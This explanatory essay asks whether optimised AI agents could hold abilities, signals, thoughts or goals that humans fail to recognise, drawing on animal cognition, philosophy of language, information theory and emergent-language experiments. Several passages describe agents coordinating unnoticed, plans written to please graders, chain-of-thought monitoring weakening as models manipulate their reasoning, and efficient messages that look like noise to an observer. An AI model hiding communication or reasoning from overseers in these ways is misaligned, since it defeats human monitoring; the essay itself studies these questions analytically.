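# Could capable optimised agents be intelligent in ways humans fail to recognise?

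## What would it mean for intelligence to go unrecognised?

Intelligence goes unrecognised when a system can solve problems, pass on information or pursue an end, and observers either miss this or attribute it to something else. Psychologists studying animals have run into this problem for more than a century. The question now arises for artificial intelligence too, because the most capable AI systems come from an automated search for whatever scores well, and the people who run the search do not write the resulting machinery and mostly cannot read it. Here, "intelligence" means roughly the ability to get good results in a range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. This loose definition is enough for now, though building a test would require a more formal one.

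### How training by reward works

An optimised agent is a system that acts in some environment and owes its present form to such a search. A common method is reinforcement learning, which can train a program to play a video game, for example. The program's core is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the picture on the screen and puts out a probability for each button. The weights are random at first, so the program plays very badly. After each batch of games, a training algorithm shifts the weights slightly, so that button presses that preceded high scores become more likely and those that preceded low scores become less likely. With enough of these adjustments, the program learns to play well.

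As a formula, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward at step t and E is the average over the games that an agent with weights θ would play. The weights affect J only through the agent's actions. Two networks that press the same buttons with the same probabilities in every situation get exactly the same J, even if an engineer could follow the working of one and make nothing of the other. So a readable interior earns no reward. Nothing forbids it either: developers can add a bonus for legibility, and the network's layout and earlier training both influence which of many equally good interiors the search ends up with. But the score alone gives no push that way.

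Chatbots have an extra training stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human writing before reinforcement learning on tasks begins.

A network computes many intermediate numbers as it processes an input. The list of numbers at one point in that computation is called an activation. Engineers with access to the network can record activations, but the numbers have no labels saying what they represent. A representation is an internal state that tracks some regularity and that the system uses in producing its behaviour. Suppose one number in a chess program rises whenever the king is in danger. If an engineer forces it down and the program starts leaving its king exposed, the number was helping to represent danger. If the program plays as before, the number may be a leftover. Quanta Magazine (2025), in an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra,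 reported that structures in language models that look important may be vestigial, meaning that the finished model no longer uses them. A striking pattern inside a network is therefore weak evidence of hidden thought until someone has checked that it affects the network's behaviour.

### Four things that could go unseen

An observer might overlook a system's abilities, communications, thoughts or goals. An ability is something the system can do when conditions allow. A communication is a signal from one system that changes what another does. "Thought" can mean just an internal step that affects what the system does next, such as working out an intermediate result, without any claim about consciousness. A goal is an outcome the system steers towards, trying another route if the first is blocked.

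An observer can detect a signal without decoding it, or decode it without knowing what purpose it serves. Imagine two warehouse robots that flash their lights at each other. An engineer who finds that one robot changes course depending on the other's flashes has detected a signal. If she can say that two short flashes mean a blocked aisle, she has decoded it. Attribution means working out whether the flashing speeds up deliveries, lets the robots save their batteries at the warehouse's expense, or serves no purpose. She might be unable to tell even if she knew what every flash meant.

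| | Detect | Decode | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The system succeeds more often than chance or a known trick would explain | Which skill produces the success, and where it gives out | Whether the skill serves the task the makers set, some other end, or none |
| Communication | A signal changes what the receiver does | What the signal stands for | Whom the exchange benefits, if anyone |
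| Thought | Altering an internal state alters the output | What the state tracks | Whether the step helps to do the job or, say, to get past an inspection |
| Goal | Behaviour keeps arriving at one outcome by different routes | Which outcome, out of several that fit the behaviour | Whether the system has adopted the outcome, is following an instruction, or needs it as a step to something else |

Agents that coordinate unnoticed could involve all four rows at once. The columns also need not come in order. A wartime listener who intercepts a coded message from a submarine to its base can tell whose purpose it serves without decoding it. The reverse could happen with AI, where an engineer reads every line of a model's plan and still cannot tell whether the plan is meant to do the work or to please whoever grades it.

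### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to see intelligence that is present. For example, a teacher gives a word problem in English to a girl who arrived from Brazil last month, and concludes from her blank page that she is weak at arithmetic. A false alarm is seeing intelligence that isn't there, such as when someone lying awake hears the stairs creak one after another as the wood cools, and is sure that a person is climbing them.

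For any given test, a stricter standard of proof means fewer false alarms but more misses, and only a better test reduces both. People can make both errors about the same system. For example, a user may read affection into a chatbot's small talk and not realise how good it is at finding security flaws in software.

People often go on describing chatbots as wanting and knowing things after they have learned how the programs work. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) proposes an evolutionary explanation for these false alarms. Throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive communication came only from living bodies that had to keep themselves alive, so a brain that treated fluency as a sign of agency was always right. Language models are fluent without having such a body. The hypothesis predicts that people will respond to the signals a system gives off, whatever they believe the system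 is, and this can be tested. Macrine takes it as settled that current models lack the agency people see in them. A reader who doubts that can still accept that neither fluency nor its absence is now a reliable sign of whether a system has agency.

de Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, attacks the problem from the side of the observer's standards. De Wynter built and trained a simple neural network inside the strategy game of the title, and proved that the game can in principle carry out any computation. Responses to prompts could stay the same if a language model ran on such a thing, or on LEGO, yet people might well interpret the behaviour differently. Hence the demand for explicit measurement criteria before anyone credits a system with understanding or morality. De Wynter takes no side on whether models have these attributes, and the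 demonstration does not favour one: an observer whom the look of the machine can sway will produce misses as readily as false alarms.

### Horses, gibbons and elephants

There are precedents in animal research. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century who answered sums by tapping a hoof. By all accounts, his owner sincerely believed that Hans could do arithmetic. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recounts how an investigation found that Hans got his answers from the questioner's face and posture. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst established this by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of his sight.

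The onlookers who credited Hans with arithmetic had detected a real ability but misidentified it. The horse could read tiny involuntary movements that the people making them did not know about. People usually tell the story as a false alarm, because Hans could not do arithmetic. It was also a miss, because nobody credited him with reading those movements while everyone discussed his sums.

Asterisk connects such credulity with the rise of behaviourism, a school that went far in the other direction and tried to explain all behaviour without mentioning thoughts or feelings. Its founder, John Watson, called in 1913 for psychology to drop consciousness altogether. Psychologists who follow this rule will never attribute a mind to something that lacks one, but they will also miss every mind that exists.

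Gibbons show how intelligence can go unrecognised. For years they did badly on tasks in which an ape must pick up a string or a stick to get food, and they seemed less intelligent than chimpanzees. But a gibbon's long, hooked hands are suited to swinging from branches and are poor at handling objects on a flat floor. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck raised the strings to where gibbons could grip them, and his gibbons solved the problem. *A cooperation experiment with white-handed gibbons (Hylobates lar)*, a later study at a Swedish wildlife park, is consistent with Beck's result. Its three gibbons learned to pull a rope for food and then needed only a few seconds each time.

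The elephant evidence is richer but messier. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington: a 61-year-old female, a 33-year-old female and her seven-year-old son, Kandula. They first placed fruit out of reach beyond the bars and provided bamboo sticks. No elephant ever used a stick to reach for the fruit, though they used the sticks to scratch themselves and pry at doors. The researchers then hung fruit overhead in the yard and added something to stand on, a plastic cube 61 centimetres high for Kandula and an aluminium tub for the females.

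For six sessions, the elephant Kandula made no progress. In the seventh, he walked away from a branch he could not pull down, came back a minute later, rolled the cube underneath it, put his front feet up and took the branch. The next day he used the cube nine times to reach food and other things. Later he fetched it from a passageway, where it was out of sight when he entered the yard, and when the researchers took it away he used a tractor tyre. He never used a stick. Foerder and colleagues think this is because an elephant holding a stick curls back the tip of its trunk, which blocks the smell and touch it uses to find food. Earlier experimenters had treated the trunk as a hand, so their tests interfered with the senses the elephants needed.

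That is a good explanation, but it rests on one elephant. The two females never moved the tub in 28 sessions. Yet keepers had several times seen one of them, Kandula's mother, move objects and stand on them to reach things when she was an adolescent. Either she had lost the ability or the habit, or the improved test missed it too. The interpretation of Kandula's behaviour is also open to argument. Foerder and colleagues call his solution insight because it came suddenly and without trial and error, but they acknowledge models of learning in which a sudden switch occurs when slowly gathered evidence crosses a threshold.

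Redesigning a test can also change what it measures. In the standard test of self-recognition, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watches whether it touches the mark. According to the review *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, two Asian elephants failed to recognise themselves in one study, although they could use the mirror to find food, and in another study one of three elephants touched the mark. *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success* (Dale and Plotnik, 2017) describes a test without a mirror. Elephants had to step onto a mat, pick up a stick tied to it, and hand the stick over, which they could not do while standing on the mat. They stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where they didn't need to. This shows that an elephant can treat its own body as an obstacle, but it is less clear whether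 that is the same as recognising itself.

Appeals to unrecognised intelligence can excuse every failure. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* describes a task in which food could drop from either end of a forked tube. One elephant learned to cover both ends fairly consistently. The researchers leave open the possibility that the others understood the problem but did not know how to act on it, or did not care to, and they note that the task required a difficult scooping motion of the trunk. They may be right, but a hypothesis of hidden ability is of little use if no failure could count against it. Foerder and colleagues did better because they named a specific obstacle and could point to Kandula, who ignored the sticks but used the cube in the same yard to get the same food.

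### Is a language model an alien?

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI is hard to measure against human intelligence in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published in September. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of repeating one simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they have no description of how the whole works that they fully understand. He writes that the resulting intelligence "is not directly comparable to human intelligence". A system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything. As it surpasses them in more ways, its capability becomes harder to judge, partly because current methods improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure.

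This is testimony from someone with unusual access, but the essay gives no figures to show how difficult measurement is. The essay is also more careful than Fortune's (2026) summary, which reported Pachocki as saying that AI is best understood as something like an alien lifeform. The essay refers to an alien mind and an alien intellect, and makes no claim about life.

The way researchers work supports his point about comparison. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026), a position paper that draws on hundreds of thousands of research articles, finds that human-centred vocabulary is common and increasing in work on language models. The assumptions it questions include the ideas that models must reason in natural language and that researchers should judge them on benchmarks originally meant for people. Those benchmarks may fail to detect abilities that models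 have, as the stick test did with elephants.

One objection is that language models learn from human writing. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), builds on an idea of the psychologist Alison Gopnik and calls the models a cultural technology, like writing and printing. They let people draw on what other people have accumulated, and are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". If this is right, calling the models alien intelligences is a category mistake, because they are catalogues of human thought and contain no separate intelligence that people could fail to recognise.

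Shalizi's description, written seventeen months before Pachocki's essay, fits the first stage of training better than the second. Pachocki reports models that carry out research projects and are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, which no catalogue does. Still, the models' initial concepts come from people, and Pachocki grants that the models can simulate aspects of human behaviour.

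That shared stock does not settle how similar the underlying machinery is. The forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that a system can predict a process well without working the same way, as a tide table does with the sea. Brain imaging offers a partial check. Researchers often measure how well activity inside a model predicts activity in a human brain, and take a high "brain score" as a sign of likeness. But The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* warns that modern models carry so much information about their input that they can score well for reasons unrelated to shared mechanism. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports a study in the journal *eLife* that used sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which differ only in word order. The models in the study organised meaning differently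 from people. This difference is not a deficit, since a chatbot can still say correctly who was bitten, but it does suggest that human text can produce human-sounding answers through a process unlike the human one.

Because reasoning models learn from human text, they write out a chain of thought, the working that comes before an answer or action, in something close to ordinary language. This has been of great practical benefit because people can read it. OpenAI has tried to avoid rewarding or punishing what the chain contains, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki calls monitoring the chain of thought OpenAI's primary bet for checking how its models behave in new situations, but says the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are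 also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and as the first stage of training improves, they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

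## Must an intelligence be recognisable in principle?

Researchers underrated gibbons and elephants, whose abilities a better test could reveal. Some philosophers and physicists have considered a harder case, an intelligence that nobody could recognise however good the test was. Its language might be impossible to translate, or its signals might look exactly like static. The best-known argument that this idea makes no sense covers only speech, and it limits what people could judge more than what could exist. The opposing arguments are mathematically sound, but they prove much less about trained AI systems than they seem to.

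### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues against conceptual relativism. This is the doctrine that different peoples or periods organise experience through different systems of concepts, so that what is real in one system may not be real in another. Davidson treats having a system of concepts as having a language, so two groups have different systems only if nobody can translate between their languages.

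Suppose some animals tap on rocks, and linguists spend a century failing to match the taps to anything. This is evidence that the taps are untranslatable, but it is equally good evidence that they are not a language. In general, anything that showed that an activity resists interpretation in our language would also show that it isn't speech. Davidson believes this conclusion but finds the argument unsatisfactory because it amounts to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He wants to reach the conclusion from premises that someone might accept independently.

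In his longer argument, Davidson asks what would make an untranslatable language a language at all. Relativists usually answer that it organises experience or fits it. Davidson replies that one can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it. A language that organised experience would likewise have to pick out events like losing a button or hearing an oboe, so it would be a lot like ours. His reply to the second answer is that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. A wholly alien system of concepts would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable", and the question becomes whether we understand truth in a language apart from translation.

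Davidson thinks we do not, and he appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence s of that language, a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p,

where p translates s into the language of the theory. For German, one such statement is "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". Where no translation exists, nobody can fill in p.

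The argument depends mostly on this last step, which also seems to be its weakest. Tarski's requirement applies to theories that we write down. It implies that we could not write a theory of truth for a language we cannot translate, but it is less clear that such a language could contain no truths. Davidson himself is cautious here, saying that he sees little hope for a test of alienness that separates truth from translation.

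Davidson also considers languages that we can translate only in part. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, the friend may have misidentified the boat or may use the word differently. We decide by assuming that most of the friend's beliefs are true, because we can't begin to interpret him otherwise. But then no principle settles whether a remaining difference lies in his concepts or in his beliefs. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts from ours. He adds that it would be just as wrong to announce that all speakers share one system of concepts.

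That conclusion allows for local breakdowns in translation, which Davidson accepts make sense against a background of general success. An AI system that speaks fluent English but has a few opaque habits would be an example. His argument also covers only speech and the beliefs and intentions that go with it. When the elephant Kandula rolled a cube under a branch, observers could see that he had solved the problem without translating anything. An agent that reliably gets results could likewise show intelligence, in the loose sense used so far, without producing a sentence.

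People can also notice a signal without being able to interpret it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sperm whales, whose calls vary in rhythm and tempo and combine in ways that depend on context, although much of their function remains unknown. This structure gives biologists a reason to keep looking, though Davidson could rightly reply that structure does not make a signal speech.

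Davidson imagines an intermediary who speaks Saturnian, which we can translate, and translates Plutonian, which we cannot. He asks how we would know that the intermediary was translating. If the intermediary told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. Anyone who relies on one AI system to explain the signals of another faces the same doubt.

### Nagel's reply

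Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs the dispute. Nagel argues against the thesis that whatever exists must be something minds like ours could conceive of. He takes the argument for this thesis to rest on the claim that if one of our general concepts, such as existence or truth, applies to a thing, then concepts within our reach can capture everything else about it.

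Nagel rejects this with an analogy. People whose minds never develop past the age of nine cannot grasp many truths that other adults can. Beings who stood to us as we stand to those people might have concepts that we could never acquire. We can say this coherently because our general ideas of existence and truth already cover the case. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2017) makes a similar comparison with squirrels, which cannot represent the fact that Greece has an economic crisis.

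The analogy makes ungraspable concepts seem likely, but Edward points out that it does not address Davidson's reason for doubting them. Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski. He explains why the natural picture appeals to most people, which will not persuade someone who thinks they have an argument against it. Nor does the analogy show that any particular system has such concepts. But it could hold even if Davidson is right about some things, as Edward's own example shows.

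A truth can be expressible in a language without being graspable by everyone who speaks it. A child who knows the rules of chess may not understand why a player resigned, even after adults explain and demonstrate on the board that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. He may know every word they use, and yet tests may show that he will never be able to follow such explanations for positions this complicated. Davidson can therefore say that our language could express any truth stated in another, and admit that we could not grasp some of the resulting sentences.

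This seems to be the more realistic worry for AI. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will come to verify machine discoveries before they understand them. They cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A system of about ten thousand agents produced the solution, together with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Such a proof must be expressible, because people designed the language it is written in, but that doesn't determine how much of it any one person can take in. The chess example also suggests that people can recognise an intelligence they cannot grasp, since the child can see who keeps winning without seeing how the mate works.

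Philosophers have not abandoned the stronger possibility. Shannon-style codes aside, languages could differ in the kinds of parts they have.

Eklund, in *Varieties of Alienness*, argues that it would be something of a miracle if the languages we know had used every possible kind of linguistic resource. But examples of alien languages are hard to give. If he explains an alien sentence in familiar terms, a sceptic will call it a familiar sentence in disguise, and if he explains it in alien terms, the sceptic will doubt that it means anything. Eklund does not think this counts strongly against alien languages, but it does mean that nobody can settle the matter by producing one.

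### Why an efficient signal looks like noise

A message can also go unrecognised even when its content is ordinary. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon measured how much information a letter of English carries, given the letters before it. He measured it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Because English is predictable, a computer that stores each letter in eight bits uses far more space than it needs. Apart from the first row, the figures below are Shannon's 1951 estimates.

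| What the code takes into account | Bits per letter | Bits for 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary storage) | 8 | 8,000 |
| There are only 26 letters | 4.70 | 4,700 |
| Some letters are commoner than others | 4.14 | 4,140 |
| The previous letter | 3.56 | 3,560 |
| The previous two letters | 3.3 | 3,300 |
| How common each word is | 2.62 | 2,620 |
| Up to about 100 letters of context | about 1 | about 1,000 |

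To get the last row, Shannon asked people to guess a text letter by letter. In one passage of 129 characters, the guesser got 89 right at the first attempt. Shannon could replace those 89 with dashes without losing information, provided the recipient had an "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make the same guesses and so could fill in the dashes. The final estimate is rough. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which would put the compressed page between 600 and 1,300 bits.

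A page of English compressed as far as possible has no visible pattern. If ones outnumbered zeros, or if some bits helped to predict later bits, the sender could use that regularity to shorten the message further. Only a recipient with the same predictor as the sender can turn the bits back into English.

Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The physical limits of communication*, extend this result to radio and light. Shannon's measure of the average information in a message is

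S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of sending message i. With no other constraint, S is largest when all messages are equally likely, and a stream of such messages looks like white noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. Lachmann and colleagues then suppose that the sender has a fixed average amount of energy to spend on each message. Physicists use the same formula for the entropy, or disorder, of a collection of light particles, and they already know what maximises it at a given energy: blackbody radiation, the glow that an ideal warm object gives off. So the most efficient transmission looks like heat. An observer cannot get round this by searching particular frequencies, because any regularity that gave the message away would mean that the encoding was not optimal.

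This sets a limit, and Lachmann and colleagues say they have not shown how to reach it. At that limit, one watt would carry about 1.6 × 10²¹ bits per second between a transmitter and receiver of one square metre each, placed a metre apart. Practical senders also have reasons to stay below the limit. A single wrong bit can garble the rest of a tightly compressed message, so engineers add redundancy that lets the receiver correct errors, and an observer might detect that redundancy. Training also gives an agent no incentive to send short messages if long ones carry no penalty.

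This is consistent with Davidson, since the thousand bits encode an English page that anyone with the decoder can read. It does refute the cruder idea that a thorough enough search for patterns would expose any message. But the result gives no reason to suspect that static is a message. If an optimal message and noise would produce the same observations with the same probability, those observations don't change the odds that there is a message. Evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the decoder, the sender's hardware or what happens after the signal arrives.

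### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues go further than Nagel and ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. As part of their case, they prove that there are more possible distinctions inside a network than there are descriptions.

Let Z be the set of all possible states of some part of the network, where a state is a list of activations. A property is any subset of Z. For example, the property "the model is representing Paris" is the set of states in which that is true. A description is a finite string of symbols. We can put all such strings in a single numbered list, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, so the set of descriptions is countable. If activations vary continuously, Z is infinite, and Cantor's theorem shows that no such list can contain all its subsets.

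To prove this, we take an endless sequence of different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and form the set of every zₙ that lacks the property described by dₙ. This set differs from the first described property at z₁, from the second at z₂, and so on, so no description picks it out. The recipe for the set does not count as a description, because it relies on a complete table of what every description means, and no string in the list supplies that table. Some properties of the network's states are therefore indescribable.

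The theorem is correct, but it also applies to a pendulum, whose angle varies continuously and which therefore has more properties than anyone could describe. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a system has alien thoughts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary ways of dividing up the possible states, and that the model never uses them. For their purposes, a property matters only if it corresponds to a stable structure that plays a part in the model's computation. They treat the existence of xeno-representations as a question for experiment.

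They also grant that real networks store numbers with finite precision. N possible states have 2^N properties, and one can in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it. The remaining gap is one of complexity, and it is enormous. Ten activations of 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ joint states, and almost every property of those states would need a description about 2¹⁶⁰ bits long.

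*Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber, 2018) distinguishes facts that we cannot state only because we lack time or memory from facts that would be beyond us even with unlimited amounts of both. The distances between every pair of grains of sand on Earth make up a fact of the first kind. It is a long conjunction of distances that are each easy to state, but nobody lives long enough to state them all. The properties of a finite network are also of the first kind, so they give no example of something that human thought is in principle unable to represent.

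The counting argument faces a further difficulty even if we pretend that activations are continuous, because any distinction a network computes can be described in a finite string. For example, the network's weights, the rules of arithmetic and a definition of "refuse" together specify the set of states that lead it to refuse a request. The network therefore never uses the indescribable properties that Cantor's theorem shows must exist.

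A file of billions of numbers is useless as an explanation, so an engineer who has this complete description of the network may understand it no better than the child understands the checkmate. Pierucci and colleagues define xeno-representations by the lack of an adequate human concept, not by the lack of a description, so the failure of the counting argument does not refute them. It only removes one quick way to establish that they exist.

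### Effects on the receiver

Even a signal that nobody can read must make some difference if it is to matter. Pierucci and colleagues describe communication between two agents as a chain,

s → ξ → a,

in which a signal s produces an internal state ξ in the receiver, which leads to an action a. An observer may be unable to interpret s or ξ. But if the signal matters to what the receiver does, then in at least one situation c there are two signals s and s′ for which

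P(a | do(s), c) ≠ P(a | do(s′), c).

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets the signal instead of waiting for it to occur. If the two sides were equal for every pair of signals in every situation, the receiver would behave the same whatever signal it was sent, and an observer who overlooked the signal would have missed nothing that affected the receiver's behaviour.

*Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (Blog of the APA, 2017) makes the more ambitious suggestion that whenever we can represent an event, we may also be able to represent its cause. If so, we could represent any alien concept that led to an action we could describe. The hypothesis is meant to explain why ineffable facts, if there are any, never seem to get in the way of ordinary inquiry, and nobody has shown that it holds for neural networks. The signal-swapping test does not depend on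 it.

In practice the test can still miss a message that changes the receiver's behaviour only a month later, or in one situation out of a million, because an experimenter has to choose what to measure and for how long. The test also requires access to the channel, which someone listening to a distant star does not have. A positive result shows an influence, but not necessarily communication. For example, interference can open a radio-controlled garage door when nobody has sent a command.

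Shannon's compressed page shows the test's power and its limits. Suppose an experimenter who reads no English replaces the thousand bits with a thousand coin tosses. The experimenter can see that the receiver now prints a different page, so the original bits must have affected what was printed. But if the code is close to ideal, the receiver's predictor will supply the spelling, the grammar and much of the sense, so the coin tosses will also produce plausible English that reads like a message, although nobody wrote it.

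## Do agents that learn to communicate invent languages people cannot read?

Agents often invent languages that people cannot understand just by looking at the messages. People might be able to work out the meaning with effort, but researchers have seldom tried for long. *A Survey on Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024) reviews 181 publications on communication that artificial agents develop by interacting, without it being programmed in advance. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used networks that were tiny by present standards, which makes it easier to see what went on in them.

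### The signalling game

Peters and colleagues trace the field to a game that the philosopher David Lewis described. A sender sees one of four objects, say a dog, a cat, a cup or a key, each equally often, and presses one of four buttons. A receiver sees which button the sender pressed, but not the object, and guesses which of the four objects it was. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

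Let P(m | o) be the probability that the sender presses button m when it sees object o, and Q(o | m) the probability that the receiver picks o when button m lights up. The average reward is

J = ¼ Σₒ Σₘ P(m | o) Q(o | m).

At the start both agents act at random, so J is 1/4. Suppose an engineer has printed the words "dog", "cat", "cup" and "key" on the buttons. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to give each object its own button. In one of these codes every word has its English meaning, and in nine of them no word does. J is 1 for all 24 codes, as long as the receiver has learned the matching code, because the formula doesn't include the words' English meanings. Ambiguity does lower J. If the sender presses "cup" for both the cup and the key, J can be at most 3/4.

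The code the agents settle on therefore depends on chance. If the sender happens to press "key" for the dog and the receiver happens to pick the dog, training makes both moves more likely, so the agents repeat that success more often. An observer who assumes the words on the buttons have their usual meanings will probably be wrong about most of them. But an observer who can see the objects as well as the buttons needs only a few dozen rounds to work out the whole code.

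### Codes with parts

Larger codes are easier to read if they are compositional, meaning each part of a message contributes its own piece of the meaning. The agents in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) developed a code of this kind. They moved around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal that could involve another agent. For example, the green agent might need the blue one to go to the red landmark. The agents shared one reward and could emit up to 20 different symbols, which had no meaning at first.

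After training, the agents had separate symbols for actions and for landmark colours, and in larger groups also for one another. The symbol for "go" usually came first, because the listener could set off towards the middle of the landmarks while it waited to hear which one. The average test reward was −0.392 with messages and −0.920 without them (higher is better). The vocabulary was small enough for Mordatch and Abbeel to label by hand.

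But the researchers had pushed the agents towards this result. One part of the reward favoured symbols that were already common, so rare ones died out. Another part encouraged clear messages by rewarding agents for predicting each other's goals. When there was only one landmark, the agents formed no symbol for it.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested how much such pushing matters. They used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent, A-BOT, saw an object, and the other, Q-BOT, had to find out two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

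In the first version, each agent had 64 symbols. A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers to name the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The agents were always right about objects from training, but got both attributes right for only 25.6% of new objects, since they had no shared names for them.

Next, Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabularies to three symbols for Q-BOT, enough for one per attribute, and twelve for A-BOT, enough for one per value. But Q-BOT used its first symbol to announce its task, and A-BOT's second answer had no meaning apart from its first. A compositional code appeared only when the researchers cut A-BOT to four symbols and wiped its memory between questions. Q-BOT now used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour, and A-BOT's 1 always meant blue in reply to X. Success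 on new objects rose to 74.4%.

Counting the possible codes makes the early results less surprising. Suppose the agents had to give each of the 64 objects a different three-letter name from an alphabet of four letters. There are 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, ways to do this. Only 82,944 of them are compositional, with one letter for colour, one for style and one for shape. Training does not pick codes at random, so the ratio isn't a probability, but compositional codes are so rare that the agents are unlikely to arrive at one if nothing steers them towards it.

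A common measure of this kind of structure is topographic similarity. The researcher lists every pair of objects, counts how many attributes differ within each pair, counts how many letters differ between the two messages, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of counts. Here are two codes for four objects:

| Object | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | AA |
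| Red square | AB | AB |
| Blue circle | BA | BB |
| Blue square | BB | BA |

In the first code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape, and the correlation is 1. In the second code, a final B means "square" after an A but "circle" after a B, and the correlation is −0.5. Agents can win the game every time with any of the 24 possible codes of this type, but eight of the codes have a correlation of 1 and sixteen have a correlation of −0.5.

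The measure depends on which attributes the researcher chooses. If the agents sort objects by a property the researcher didn't choose, a perfectly systematic code can get a low score.

### Signals about something other than the picture

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found agents that did seem to use a property nobody had listed. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender and a receiver saw the same two photographs, drawn from 463 kinds of thing, and the sender used one of 100 symbols to indicate one of the photographs. The agents succeeded essentially every time, but that alone doesn't show that they had symbols for things like beavers.

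Bouchacourt and Baroni checked this by measuring how similar each agent's activations were for every pair of photographs, then correlating these similarities between agents. The correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the image-recognition network that supplied its input was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in that network and −0.27 in the sender. Photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the network and 0.94 in the sender.

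The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. The agents still picked the right one of two noise patterns 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second group had trained on a harder game, in which the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. This should have forced them to communicate about the kind of thing shown, such as a beaver, yet they scored 87% on noise and 83% on their own game. When the researchers kept a pair of noise patterns and changed only which one was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. So a symbol expressed some comparison between the two images rather than naming a thing. The comparison was based on what Bouchacourt and Baroni call "inscrutable low-level relational properties".

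*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that this should not be surprising, because agents can win such games by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of an image that might depend only on its pixels. The paper looks for conditions that encourage agents to signal what a picture shows, using a game in which the receiver must find the target among 128 images.

### When English drifts

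Starting with agents that already use English might avoid this. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, tested this with two translation programs, one from French to English and the other from that English to German. Both had already been trained on human translations. The researchers then trained them together, rewarding the first according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence, but not for the quality of its English.

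They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a human one. The last two rows of the table show results with added rewards for readable English.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second program learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, with no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
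| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With no constraint, the German improved by about eight points and the English collapsed. One pair of programs began using "punk" to mean "child". In 15 of the 35 test sentences where the reference English had "child", the first program wrote "punk". No training text had linked the two words. The second program could turn a message about a punk "sitting sitting on on a broken" into the correct German for a child sitting on a rock.

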